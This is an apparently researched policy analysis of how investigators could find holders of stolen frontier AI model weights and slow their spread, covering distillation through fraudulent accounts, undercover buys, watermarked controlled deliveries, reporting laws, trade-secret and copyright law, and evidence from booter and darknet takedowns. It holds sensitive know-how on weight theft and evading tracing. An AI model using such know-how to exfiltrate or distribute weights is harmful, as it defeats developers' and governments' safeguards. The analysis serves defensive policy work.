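Even a company that sees nearly everything its customers do can miss one who uses many accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might make, so the pattern becomes suspicious only when someone groups the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that the prompts in three earlier campaigns differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus.

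Customers' prompts can also reveal who they are. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, in *Афера десятилетия* (2026), summarises Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their users' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fake accounts and servers in Singapore and Japan. Even so, Anthropic could tell that one request came from somebody connected to the Chinese military, who had uploaded footage from hundreds of security cameras in Chengdu. Another came from a network operator at a Russian military agency, who had passed on working keys to a defence ministry database.

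If such prompts went to a stolen copy, the person running it would see them, but the developer would not. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* points out that anyone who forwards customers' requests can read all of them. The logs of a service that ran on stolen weights could therefore be the best available record of who used the model and for what. Like the customer in the table's last row, a holder who runs a copy for private use leaves no records with anyone else.

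Sales records would not show how many people had used the stolen model, because a reseller with a copy could serve most customers a cheaper model instead. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with 84 per cent for the real one.

### Buyers, informants and seized records

Few customers are visible from outside, so investigators will probably have to get their names from a seller. An undercover officer can pose as a buyer, subject to the law on warrants and entrapment. A successful purchase gives the police a payment address, a record of how the seller delivers, and a file they can compare with the original. If the developer marked its copies, the file may also show where the thief got it. But the seller can send every buyer an identical file, so the police may learn nothing about the other customers from the purchase.

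The purchase also pays the thief. An undercover officer could have bought Mistral's files from TeamPCP to keep them off the market, but the group might have kept a copy, and the money might have encouraged another theft.

Informants can report things that leave no record, such as a sale agreed in conversation or a drive that changed hands. They may be rival sellers, dissatisfied customers, or people under arrest who hope for a lighter sentence. If the market is as divided as the one Qian describes, each informant knows only a few other participants. Informants may also accuse a competitor or exaggerate to please the police, so investigators should look for a payment or a file that confirms the story.

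A seller's own records may be the best way to identify buyers. Help Net Security reported that the records exposed in the WormGPT breach listed each user's subscription, contact and payment details. Police who seized a server with similar records could find most of the seller's customers at once. A thief who sold weights to five buyers would not need a customer database and could delete every message, but the buyers might keep their copies of the messages.

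### Controlled delivery of marked copies

In a controlled delivery, the police let an illicit item reach its buyer and watch who collects it. They might do this with a stolen model by arresting the seller and taking over the seller's account, or by persuading the seller to cooperate. Each buyer would get a copy with a different forensic watermark. If one buyer's copy later turns up on someone else's computer, it must have come from that buyer, directly or through other people. The developer's own watermark can't show this because it is the same in every copy from one theft.

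The police could make the marked copies quickly with the developer's help. But the marks could arouse suspicion, because two customers who compare hashes will find that their files differ. The police could quantise each copy slightly differently to explain the difference, and use collusion-resistant codes in case the customers average their files.

The danger is that the police would be distributing the model. Officers who follow a parcel of drugs can replace most of the contents with something harmless and seize the rest at the door, but a buyer of weights can copy them soon after the download finishes and send the copy to someone unknown to the police. If each delivery carried a 10 per cent chance of this, the chance of at least one copy escaping over five deliveries would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The watermark may later show which buyer was responsible, but identifying the buyer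 would not undo the leak.

How much danger a delivery adds depends on whether the buyer could have got the weights elsewhere. If several sellers are offering the same weights, a determined buyer would probably get them anyway, and a marked copy at least makes that buyer traceable. If the police have caught the only seller, every delivery gives the weights to someone who would not otherwise have had them. In that case, learning the names of a few customers hardly seems to justify handing over a working copy of a dangerous model.

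A fake copy avoids this problem. The police could send a file of random numbers with the right size and format, and would still learn how the buyer paid and where the download went. The buyer would discover the file was fake on first running it, and might warn others. An open-weight model would be convincing for longer, as one was for WormGPT's customers, but a buyer who compared the file with published models could recognise it.

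The police could also damage a real copy, by adding noise to the weights or training the model to perform badly at dangerous tasks. This is risky because fine-tuning, which can remove refusals, might also restore some of the lost ability. Before sending such a copy, the police would need experts to try hard to repair it.

The police could also sell access instead of the file, using a decoy service that claims to offer the stolen model but answers from an ordinary one. They would see every prompt without creating a new holder. Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and criminals sent it the complete instructions for an automated hacking tool. Help Net Security reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly from people looking for models to use. But the visitors might be hard to identify.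 Symantec received a related request from a different address a day after the first, so the address alone would not have shown that the two were connected.

### Estimating the holders nobody has found

Whatever method the police use to find holders, they will want to know how many they have missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If 40 per cent of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40 per cent of all the fish.

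Two separate searches for holders can take the place of the two catches. If the first finds n₁ holders, the second finds n₂, and m people appear in both, the estimated total N is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the police find 40 holders by tracing payments and 30 through informants, and 12 people are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 holders. The police have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 of them, so about 42 are still unknown.

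An estimate from lists this short is rough. If there really are 100 holders, two independent searches of these sizes would usually both find between 8 and 16 of the same people. An overlap of 8 would give an estimate of 150 holders, and an overlap of 16 would give 75.

The bigger problem is that the searches may not be independent. Informants may have told the police which payments to trace, so that the same people appear on both lists. If the overlap were 20 instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 60. The police would know of 50 people and think only 10 were missing.

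Careful buyers cause a similar error even if the two teams never speak. Suppose there are 200 holders, half of them careless and half careful, and each search finds 60 per cent of the careless ones but only 10 per cent of the careful ones. Each list would have about 70 names, with about 37 in common, so the estimate would be 70 × 70 / 37, or roughly 132. The police would have found 103 people and would expect to find another 29, when there were really 97 more. A spy service that used no forum, broker or traceable payment might have no chance of appearing in either search, in which case the estimate would not include it.

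Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one team watches English-language forums and another watches Chinese-language ones, their lists may hardly overlap because the two markets have different customers. This could easily happen, since Okta's *Free tokens for sale* finds that offers of resold access in Chinese appear to outnumber those in English. With no overlap, the formula would require dividing by zero. People who use more than one alias can also inflate the estimate. If the police failed to recognise four of the 12 people on both lists, they would estimate 150 holders instead of 100.

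The number of holders may also change between the searches. If new people obtain copies and nobody gives one up, the formula estimates the number at the second search. If some people also delete their copies, the estimate will tend to be higher than the true number on either date. Arrests after the first search would distort the estimate further, because the people arrested are unlikely to appear in the second.

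A third search can expose some of these problems, because the police can make a separate estimate from each pair of lists. If two pairs give estimates of about 100 and the other gives 40, the two lists behind the estimate of 40 probably draw on the same information. A third search is less help with people who hide well from every method. Such people are likely to be common among buyers of a stolen frontier model, so the police should generally treat the estimate as a minimum if they are confident they have matched the aliases correctly.

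## Legal powers to investigate, seize and prosecute

Police can't look for the holders of a stolen model until they know about the theft, and the developer is usually the first to find out. In the United States, the state laws on frontier AI don't require the developer to report stolen weights until somebody has been hurt.

### Who has to report a theft

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, has the broadest trigger for reporting. Companies that sign the code promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it or reasonably suspecting it. The code counts exfiltration of weights as such a breach, and its glossary defines exfiltration to include any access or transfer by an unauthorised actor, whether or not harm follows.

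The wording is slightly awkward for theft, because the duty applies when the "involvement of their model" led to the breach. If a person steals the weights, the model is what was taken, not a cause of the breach. The glossary suggests that the drafters meant to include ordinary theft, but a developer reluctant to report could dispute that. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

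The code is also voluntary, and Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but it defines these by their results, such as death or disrupted infrastructure. A theft that has not yet caused such harm may not have to be reported under the Act.

California's *SB 53* (2025) treats exfiltration of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, neither deadline applies to a theft that has not yet killed or injured anyone, even if the thief is offering the weights to people who want to build a biological weapon and the danger may be imminent.

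An earlier text from the New York State Senate had a wider trigger than California's, covering the theft of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act still had this trigger, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced the trigger with California's injury condition. The 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the fines as $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

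*Big tech, meet big oversight*, by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, shows that Illinois has copied the injury condition. The firm advises companies to prepare before January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the duties begin in January 2028.

| Rule | Covers a theft that has injured nobody? | First deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
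| EU code of practice | Yes | 5 days | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | No | 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | Amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | 72 hours | Not yet in effect |

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would close the gap. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, as reportable without mentioning injury, and describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but only by an order against its developer, which would not stop a thief from using a stolen copy. The original version would have overridden the state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative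 Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

Securities law may require disclosure sooner than any of these. A company listed in the United States must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Anthropic, which has filed for a listing, could come under this rule. The disclosure would warn everyone holding a copy of the weights. Investigators who want to keep watching them would have to ask the Attorney General to approve a delay, initially of up to 30 days, on grounds of national security or public safety.

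### What the thief and the seller can be charged with

Trade-secret law fits stolen weights best. Under the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. A closed frontier model should easily meet the first condition. A defence lawyer might dispute the second by citing reports that OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of RAND's level 3, but a company can take reasonable measures without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service.

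The Act creates two main offences. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison and requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and requires the defendant to intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it. Both cover people who copy, send, buy or possess the secret, so sellers and buyers can be prosecuted as well as the original thief.

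Until December 2012, someone who stole an AI model that its developer used only internally might have had a defence to charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The Act covered only trade secrets connected with a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. In 2009, Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, uploaded code from the bank's high-speed trading system to a server in Germany just before he left for another firm. A jury convicted him, but a federal appeals court threw out the convictions in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). The court held that the Act did not apply because Goldman had never meant to sell or license the system. Congress then amended the Act to cover products and services used in, or intended for use in, interstate or foreign commerce.

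Aleynikov also won on a second charge, under the federal law against moving stolen goods across state lines. The court held that code sent over the internet was not "goods", because he had taken nothing physical. The 2012 amendment did not change that law, so prosecutors would struggle to use it against someone who transferred weights online. New York then prosecuted Aleynikov under a state law against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. In 2018 the state's highest court upheld that conviction because the copied code physically existed on the server's drive, reasoning that would also cover a weights file.

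The best-known prosecution over AI secrets, which did not involve model weights, was of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential material about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors proved the link to a foreign government partly through his application to a Chinese talent programme. The case suggests that a jury can understand evidence about technical AI secrets, but prosecutors had a named employee and Google's logs, and they would have neither against a buyer known only by an alias.

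Peter Williams, a former division head at the US defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of trade-secret theft. He had sold a Russian broker at least eight software components for breaking into computers, in exchange for cryptocurrency. An insider who sold stolen model weights could face the same charge.

Computer-intrusion law is more useful against outsiders than against employees who already have access. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to open a file doesn't exceed their access by opening it for a bad reason. The 50 employees in Nevo's example are all allowed to read the weights, so one of them might steal the weights without breaking the part of the Act that covers unauthorised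 access. A buyer who never accessed the developer's computers would also be hard to charge under the Act, unless they had helped to plan the break-in.

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive gives owners civil claims against people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose a secret, but leaves criminal penalties to each member state. A separate 2013 directive requires every member state to make hacking a crime. Police in two EU countries might therefore have quite different powers over a buyer who took no part in the hack.

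### What a buyer has to know

To convict a buyer of theft of trade secrets, US prosecutors must prove that the buyer knew the weights were stolen or otherwise taken without authorisation. They must also prove that the buyer intended someone other than the owner to profit, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed.

If an advertisement describes the file as stolen, it is easy to prove that anyone who answered it knew. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can also treat a buyer as knowing the file was stolen if the buyer believed this was probably true and took deliberate steps not to confirm it. A company that is offered a suspiciously good model at a tiny price, and tells its engineers not to ask where it came from, would risk being treated this way.

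Someone further down the chain may know much less about the theft. If a holder fine-tunes a stolen model and sells it as an improved open-weight one, the buyer may believe the claim. A fingerprint could prove where the file came from, but not that the buyer knew it was stolen. A person who downloads the weights out of curiosity might know they are stolen but have no plan to make money, which leaves the economic motive in doubt. Customers of a service that runs on a stolen model never receive the weights, so it would be hard to show that they bought or possessed them.

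Civil law requires less proof of what the holder knew than criminal law does. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 applies to someone who knew or had reason to know that another person had obtained the secret improperly, and the EU Trade Secrets Directive also covers people who ought to have known. A developer can strengthen a civil or criminal case by writing to a suspected holder and identifying the file, since the holder can't credibly plead ignorance after that. But the letter also gives the holder a reason to hide the copy, so it is a poor choice while police are still watching the holder.

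### Whether copyright covers weights

US copyright may not protect model weights, though a developer that finds its weights on a website will probably think of it first, as Meta did when it sent takedown notices over LLaMA. Copyright protects the original expression of a human author. Engineers choose a model's training data, architecture and settings, but an algorithm calculates the value of each weight. The cost of training doesn't strengthen the developer's claim, because copyright requires originality, however much effort the work took. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused on that ground to protect a telephone company's alphabetical listings.

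US courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. There is a reasonable argument that it does. US law defines a computer program as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result, which could describe weights, and engineers shape the weights through many choices. But that influence may not be enough if the engineers couldn't predict or control what the numbers would be.

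The EU has a separate right that protects investment in databases. In a 2004 case about horse-racing data, its highest court held that this right protects investment in collecting existing data but not in creating new data. Training creates the weights, so developers would probably struggle to rely on the right.

Uncertainty over whether model weights have copyright weakens takedown notices. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that promptly removes material after a notice is protected from copyright damages over what its users posted. If the weights have no copyright, the website doesn't risk those damages by ignoring the notice. Many will comply anyway, because checking is more trouble than deleting a file. If the uploader objects, the website may restore the file unless the developer sues, usually within about two weeks. An objection requires a name and address, so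 an anonymous thief is unlikely to send one. If somebody does, the developer has to decide whether to sue and risk a ruling that weights have no copyright, which would weaken all its later notices.

A developer may have a stronger claim over other files in the same package than over the weights. Copyright protects most ordinary program code, and if the thief posted such code with the weights, a website that removes the whole package will remove the weights too.

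Trade-secret law has no notice-and-takedown system like the one in US copyright law. Section 230, a US statute, protects websites from most civil claims over their users' posts. It makes an exception for intellectual-property claims, but Congress specified that the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't count as intellectual-property law for this purpose. A website could therefore probably refuse a trade-secret owner's demand to remove stolen weights and defeat a federal civil claim. Section 230 doesn't cover federal crimes, so a website that knowingly keeps stolen weights online might still face prosecution.

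### When a secret stops being secret

The weakness of trade-secret law is that the information can stop being secret. In October 1999, DeCSS, a program that broke the encryption on DVDs, appeared online. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the encryption system, sued Andrew Bunner and others who had reposted the program, and a judge ordered them to take it down.

In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, the California Supreme Court held in 2003 that free speech did not prevent a judge from forbidding someone to publish a genuine trade secret. But in 2004 a lower appeals court cancelled the judge's order, because so many people had already posted the program that the encryption method was probably no longer secret when the association asked for the order. The court added that a trade secret may survive being posted on the internet if the post is obscure or disappears quickly.

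If a thief sells weights to five buyers who all keep them private, the model is almost certainly still secret, and courts can act against all five. If one buyer then shares the weights by torrent and thousands of people download them, the developer may lose its claim against everyone who downloads them afterwards, because a court would have little reason to order one person to delete weights that anybody can get. The thief remains liable for the original theft, since the model was secret at the time. Similarly, the EU directive lets someone under an injunction have it lifted if the information has stopped being secret through no fault of theirs.

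The authorities have a legal reason to act early, separate from the danger of the model itself. If they spend a week watching a seller, the weights could be released in a public torrent in the meantime, and prosecutors would then have few charges to bring against the new holders. The developer should also keep a record that it stayed quiet at the request of the police. Otherwise a defendant might argue that the company let copies circulate and so failed to take reasonable measures to protect its trade secret.

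### Seizing drives and searching hidden computers

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a developer ask a judge to have property seized before the suspected holder knows about the case. The developer must show that an ordinary court order wouldn't work because the holder would ignore or evade it, and that the holder would hide or destroy the material if warned. It must also show that this person actually has the secret, and describe what officers should seize and, as far as reasonably possible, where it is. The court holds a hearing within seven days, and anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can claim damages.

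This would suit a developer that knows a former employee has the weights on a drive at home. It is of little use against someone known only by an alias, because the developer can't show who has the file or where it is.

Since a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure took effect in December 2016, a US judge in a district connected with a crime can approve a remote search of a computer if someone has used technology to conceal its location. Agents might, for example, send the suspect a program that reports the computer's real IP address. Before the change, judges could generally authorise searches only within their own district, which was a problem if the suspect used a VPN and could be anywhere. This limit came up in litigation over Playpen, a child-abuse website whose hidden visitors the FBI had traced under a single warrant.

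The rule gives agents permission to search a computer but not the technical means to access it, and the computer may turn out to be abroad, where a US warrant has no force. Agents must also make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, though a judge can let them delay this.

A warrant must also be specific. According to Uren, the US Supreme Court ruled in mid-2026 that police need a warrant to have companies search phone-location data, but did not decide how narrow the warrant must be. A demand that a cloud company search every customer's storage for stolen weights would raise a similar problem. A warrant for the accounts that downloaded one specific file would be easier to defend.

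### Deleting copies remotely

Early in 2021, hackers broke into thousands of organisations' email servers through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange software. They left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. In April the FBI obtained a warrant to remove web shells from hundreds of servers in the United States without asking the owners first. Agents connected to each web shell with its password, copied it as evidence and commanded the server to delete it. They did not fix the flaws in Exchange or remove any other malicious software.

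The warrant relied on another part of the new Rule 41, which lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts. The warrant shows that a judge may approve deletion as well as copying, but it is a weak precedent for deleting stolen weights from a buyer's computer. The email servers' owners had not chosen to have the web shells, and almost none would have wanted to keep them, but a buyer has chosen to keep the weights, may have a backup, and is unlikely to have left the FBI an easy way in. The provision for hacked computers also wouldn't apply to the buyer's own machine.

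The precedent fits better when criminals have installed a stolen model on another company's hacked cloud server. The company is a victim, as the Exchange owners were, and would probably welcome the deletion. Agents would still want to copy the server's logs before deleting the model.

### Records and suspects in other countries

Logs can disappear before a foreign court considers a request for them, so the first step is to preserve them. Without a court order, US investigators can require a service provider to keep existing records for 90 days and can renew the demand once. They still need legal authority to read most of those records. Members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which include the United States and most of Europe, run 24-hour contact points for urgent preservation requests.

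The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. It also allows agreements that let another country's police send orders directly to US companies, and Britain and Australia have such agreements. Within most of the EU, rules that began to apply in August 2026 let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. These arrangements could get investigators a file host's download logs quickly enough to be useful. None of them would force a Russian host to cooperate, and Chinese payment companies would answer to the Chinese authorities.

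When a suspect is out of reach, the government can impose sanctions without a criminal conviction. Sanctions freeze any property the person has in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them. A law that took effect in January 2023 provides specifically for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of US trade secrets. In February 2026 the government sanctioned Operation Zero, the Russian broker in the Williams case, and its owner.

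Sanctions can make it harder for a seller to use banks and exchanges, but they don't remove any copies of the weights, and the government must first identify whom to sanction. They work better alongside a seizure. Uren reports that the Justice Department seized cloud infrastructure that the Cambodian conglomerate Huione had used for money laundering, while the Treasury announced further sanctions on the group. The US government could take the same steps against a criminal marketplace for weights if it used US cloud companies.

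### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended export controls to model weights under a new category, ECCN 4E091. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California later used. It required companies to get a licence to export these weights almost anywhere, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and 18 close allies. The new duties were to begin on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

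The control would have helped prosecutors after a theft, because wilfully breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and they don't have to prove that the item was a trade secret or that the sender wanted to profit. But the category excluded published weights, so a defendant might have argued that it no longer covered a model once a thief had posted it. An announcement alone also doesn't repeal a rule, so a prosecutor would need to check what was in force on the day of the transfer.

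In 2026 the government briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Uren writes that the controls effectively stopped everyone from using the models, and that Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted them. He thinks the controls would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because nobody could use the models. They would have done less to stop a thief, who can run a copy without the developer's permission.

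Since then the government has concentrated on chips. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. A week later it added Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six other firms in South-East Asia to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. These measures could make it harder for a foreign holder to run a very large model, but they don't make possessing the weights illegal.

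Diplomacy also limits the government's use of the list. More than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to be added in June, according to a Reuters report that Uren cites, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The government might therefore not act against a Chinese company even if investigators had good evidence that it held stolen weights.

### Limits on undercover sales

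An undercover officer who offers stolen weights for sale has to avoid entrapment, which is persuading someone to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent more than two years sending a man letters and surveys before he ordered illegal pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was inclined to break the law before the government first approached him.

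Someone who has already posted on a forum asking for stolen weights would have a weak entrapment defence. The defence would be much stronger for the founder of a struggling company who had never looked for stolen weights and gave in after ten messages offering a frontier model for $500. Officers should therefore answer existing requests where they can, offer realistic prices and keep every message. They can also establish what the buyer knew by stating plainly that the weights are stolen and recording the reply.

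Officers can make a case without handing over a real model. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), an FBI agent posed as a technology broker offering secrets about how to make the cancer drug Taxol. A federal appeals court held that, on a charge of attempt or conspiracy, prosecutors didn't have to prove that the information was really a trade secret, as long as the defendants believed it was. The same reasoning would apply to a buyer who paid for a file of random numbers believing it was a stolen model, so the need for a conviction is not a good reason to release a dangerous one.

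European courts may be stricter than American ones about entrapment. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two undercover officers asked a man with no criminal record to get them heroin. The European Court of Human Rights found his trial unfair because the officers had incited the offence rather than simply observing it. British courts can stop a prosecution if the police created the crime, but the courts let officers offer the kind of opportunity that anyone else might have offered. If a buyer might be tried in Europe, American officers who make the first approach could ruin the case there, even if a US court would have accepted it.

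## Ways to slow the spread and how well they work

Police can seize only the copies they find, so most efforts to slow the spread try to make the next copy harder to get or run. Nobody has measured how well this works on stolen frontier weights. The best measurements of similar efforts come from online drug markets and booters, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline.

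### Taking the file off public sites

When a thief posts weights as a torrent, only one computer has the whole file at first. If it uploads at 100 megabits per second, nobody else can have a complete copy of a 500-gigabyte model for about 11 hours, though a faster connection shortens this. If the developer persuades the thief's internet provider or hosting company to cut the connection in that time, the torrent stalls. Once several other people have the complete file, any of them can keep sharing it. Meta sent its takedown notice to GitHub 17 days after LLaMA leaked, far too late to stop the torrent this way. A careful thief could defeat the tactic by putting copies on several servers before announcing the torrent.

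Once stolen weights have been posted online, removing the file only makes it harder to find. A website can block exact copies by their hash, but it needs a fingerprint test to catch altered ones. Search engines can also drop links. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and that booters, which are websites selling denial-of-service attacks, have almost disappeared from search results. Dropping links probably stops people who are merely curious, but a determined buyer can get a link from a chat channel.

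The large size of a frontier model should slow its spread. Few people will keep half a terabyte online for strangers to download, so a torrent could become unavailable once the first downloaders lose interest, though they would still have their own copies.

### Closing forums and websites

In October 2016 HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised DDoS attacks for hire. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) counted attacks using honeypots, decoy machines that attackers mistake for ones they can exploit. They compared weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019 with predictions based on trend and season. After the closure, attacks were 30 per cent below the prediction for 13 weeks. The closure took little effort, since the forum's owner acted after a phone call with an FBI agent. But police had arrested the alleged operators of two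 booters in the preceding weeks, which may explain part of the drop.

Seizing the booters' websites had a shorter effect. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 domain names and arrested three alleged operators, and Collier and colleagues found that attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) concludes that the seizures did not help victims, because the badly configured machines that booters use to amplify their traffic probably stayed online. One seized booter also had a spare address ready, which was among the million most popular websites within three days. The research behind the article found a smaller drop in attacks, and Collier and colleagues suggest this is because it covered only four months and so could not adjust for seasonal changes.

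In a larger operation in December 2022, police seized 49 domains from 48 booters, about half of those operating. Vu and colleagues found that over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. The new sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than the old ones. Attacks fell but recovered within about six weeks, perhaps because customers had found other booters. Christmas may also explain part of the initial drop, since attacks often decline then. When police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, every booter came back and the researchers found no significant effect on attacks.

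Online drug markets recovered within months of Operation Onymous, in which police in the United States and 16 European countries closed several markets in November 2014. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five large markets for 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it. Police seized three of them. Sales fell for nine weeks, even on the two that police left alone, and then rose well above their earlier level. The data had too many gaps for a proper statistical test, so the researchers relied on the general trend. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) found a faster recovery across many closures. Total trade returned to normal in nine days on average, with a median of three.

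Researchers disagree about where the sellers went. Twelve weeks after the closures, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni could find only 8 per cent of the closed markets' sellers on the two surviving markets. Ladegaard, in *Crime displacement in digital drug markets* (2019), found 357 of 672 sellers from Silk Road 2, one of the closed markets, on Agora, one of the survivors, or at least 53 per cent. Ladegaard suggests that the choice of markets or the quality of the data may explain the gap. Another likely reason is that the 8 per cent covers only people who had sold exclusively on closed markets. Among those who already sold on both kinds, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found 89 per cent still trading, and Ladegaard's count may include many such people. If so, sellers who already have an account on a surviving market get through a closure easily, while the rest may quit or come back under another name.

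| Action | Source | Measured effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, 2016 | Collier and colleagues | Attacks 30% lower | 13 weeks |
| Police close the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | Collier and colleagues | Attacks 21% lower | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | Collier and colleagues | Attacks 32% lower | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 booter domains, December 2022 | Vu and colleagues | Attacks 20–40% lower | 6 weeks at most |
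| Police seize 13 booter domains, May 2023 | Vu and colleagues | No significant change | None |
| Operation Onymous, 2014 | Décary-Hétu and Giommoni | Fewer drug sales | 9 weeks |

### What a few weeks' delay is worth

These results should apply fairly well to a service that sells access to a stolen model. Like a booter, it needs servers, an address that customers can find, and repeat customers. If police closed it, it would probably return within days but lose many of its customers.

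Findings about closing drug markets apply less well to sales of the weights file itself. Drug users have to keep buying, but someone who has bought the weights never needs the seller again. Closing the market does not stop existing holders, each of whom can supply others without it. A seller may also need only five buyers, so those sales could still go ahead even if a forum lost most of its members.

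On the other hand, a temporary drop in sales could have a more lasting effect on the spread of weights than on that of drugs. Suppose the number of holders doubles every four weeks because buyers resell, and a takedown cuts that growth rate by 30 per cent for six weeks. The takedown prevents 0.3 × 6/4 = 0.45 of a doubling. If growth then returns to its old rate, there will be about 27 per cent fewer holders at every later date than without the takedown. The benefit shrinks if frustrated buyers wait and buy later. Even then, the delay has some value if open-weight models will catch up in six months, because six weeks is nearly a quarter of that time.

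### Arresting the main seller

Arresting one seller may just send customers to another. Dutch police arrested HollandOnline, a leading seller of the drug MDMA on Agora, in December 2014. Ladegaard compared the four weeks before the arrest with the four weeks after, leaving out Christmas. HollandOnline had earned about $11,800 a week. After the arrest, the other established Dutch sellers together earned about $7,000 a week more, replacing 59 per cent of the lost sales. The effect in the paper's statistical model is −0.02 with a standard error of 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from chance, though Ladegaard calls the arrest moderately successful.

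The other Dutch sellers already had MDMA to sell, but early in the sale of a stolen model, there may be no other seller. Buyers may know only the person who supplied them, so arresting that person could leave new customers with no one to buy from.

One seller can account for most of the spread. Suppose ten people have the model. One would sell it to 12 others, two would each give it to a friend, and seven would keep it to themselves. That makes 14 new holders, or 1.4 for each original holder. If the new holders behaved the same way, they would add about 20 more, then 27, and so on. If police arrest the seller before any of the 12 sales, the other nine create only two new holders, or about 0.22 each. At that rate, the spread would stop after about three more people. This works only if no remaining holder takes over the selling, and someone is more likely to do so as the number of copies grows.

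Police can sometimes do more damage by arresting a supplier whom other sellers depend on. When police closed Webstresser in April 2018, several smaller booters disappeared too, and Collier and colleagues believe these had been reselling its attacks. A server that runs a stolen model for several resellers would be a similar target.

Once the weights are openly published, arresting any one person makes little difference, because nobody depends on a particular supplier. Arresting the person who uploads the most would slow downloads, but the others could still supply every piece of the file. Police may still want to arrest the original thief to punish the theft and prevent another, but that arrest won't stop the copying.

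### Denying holders the computing power

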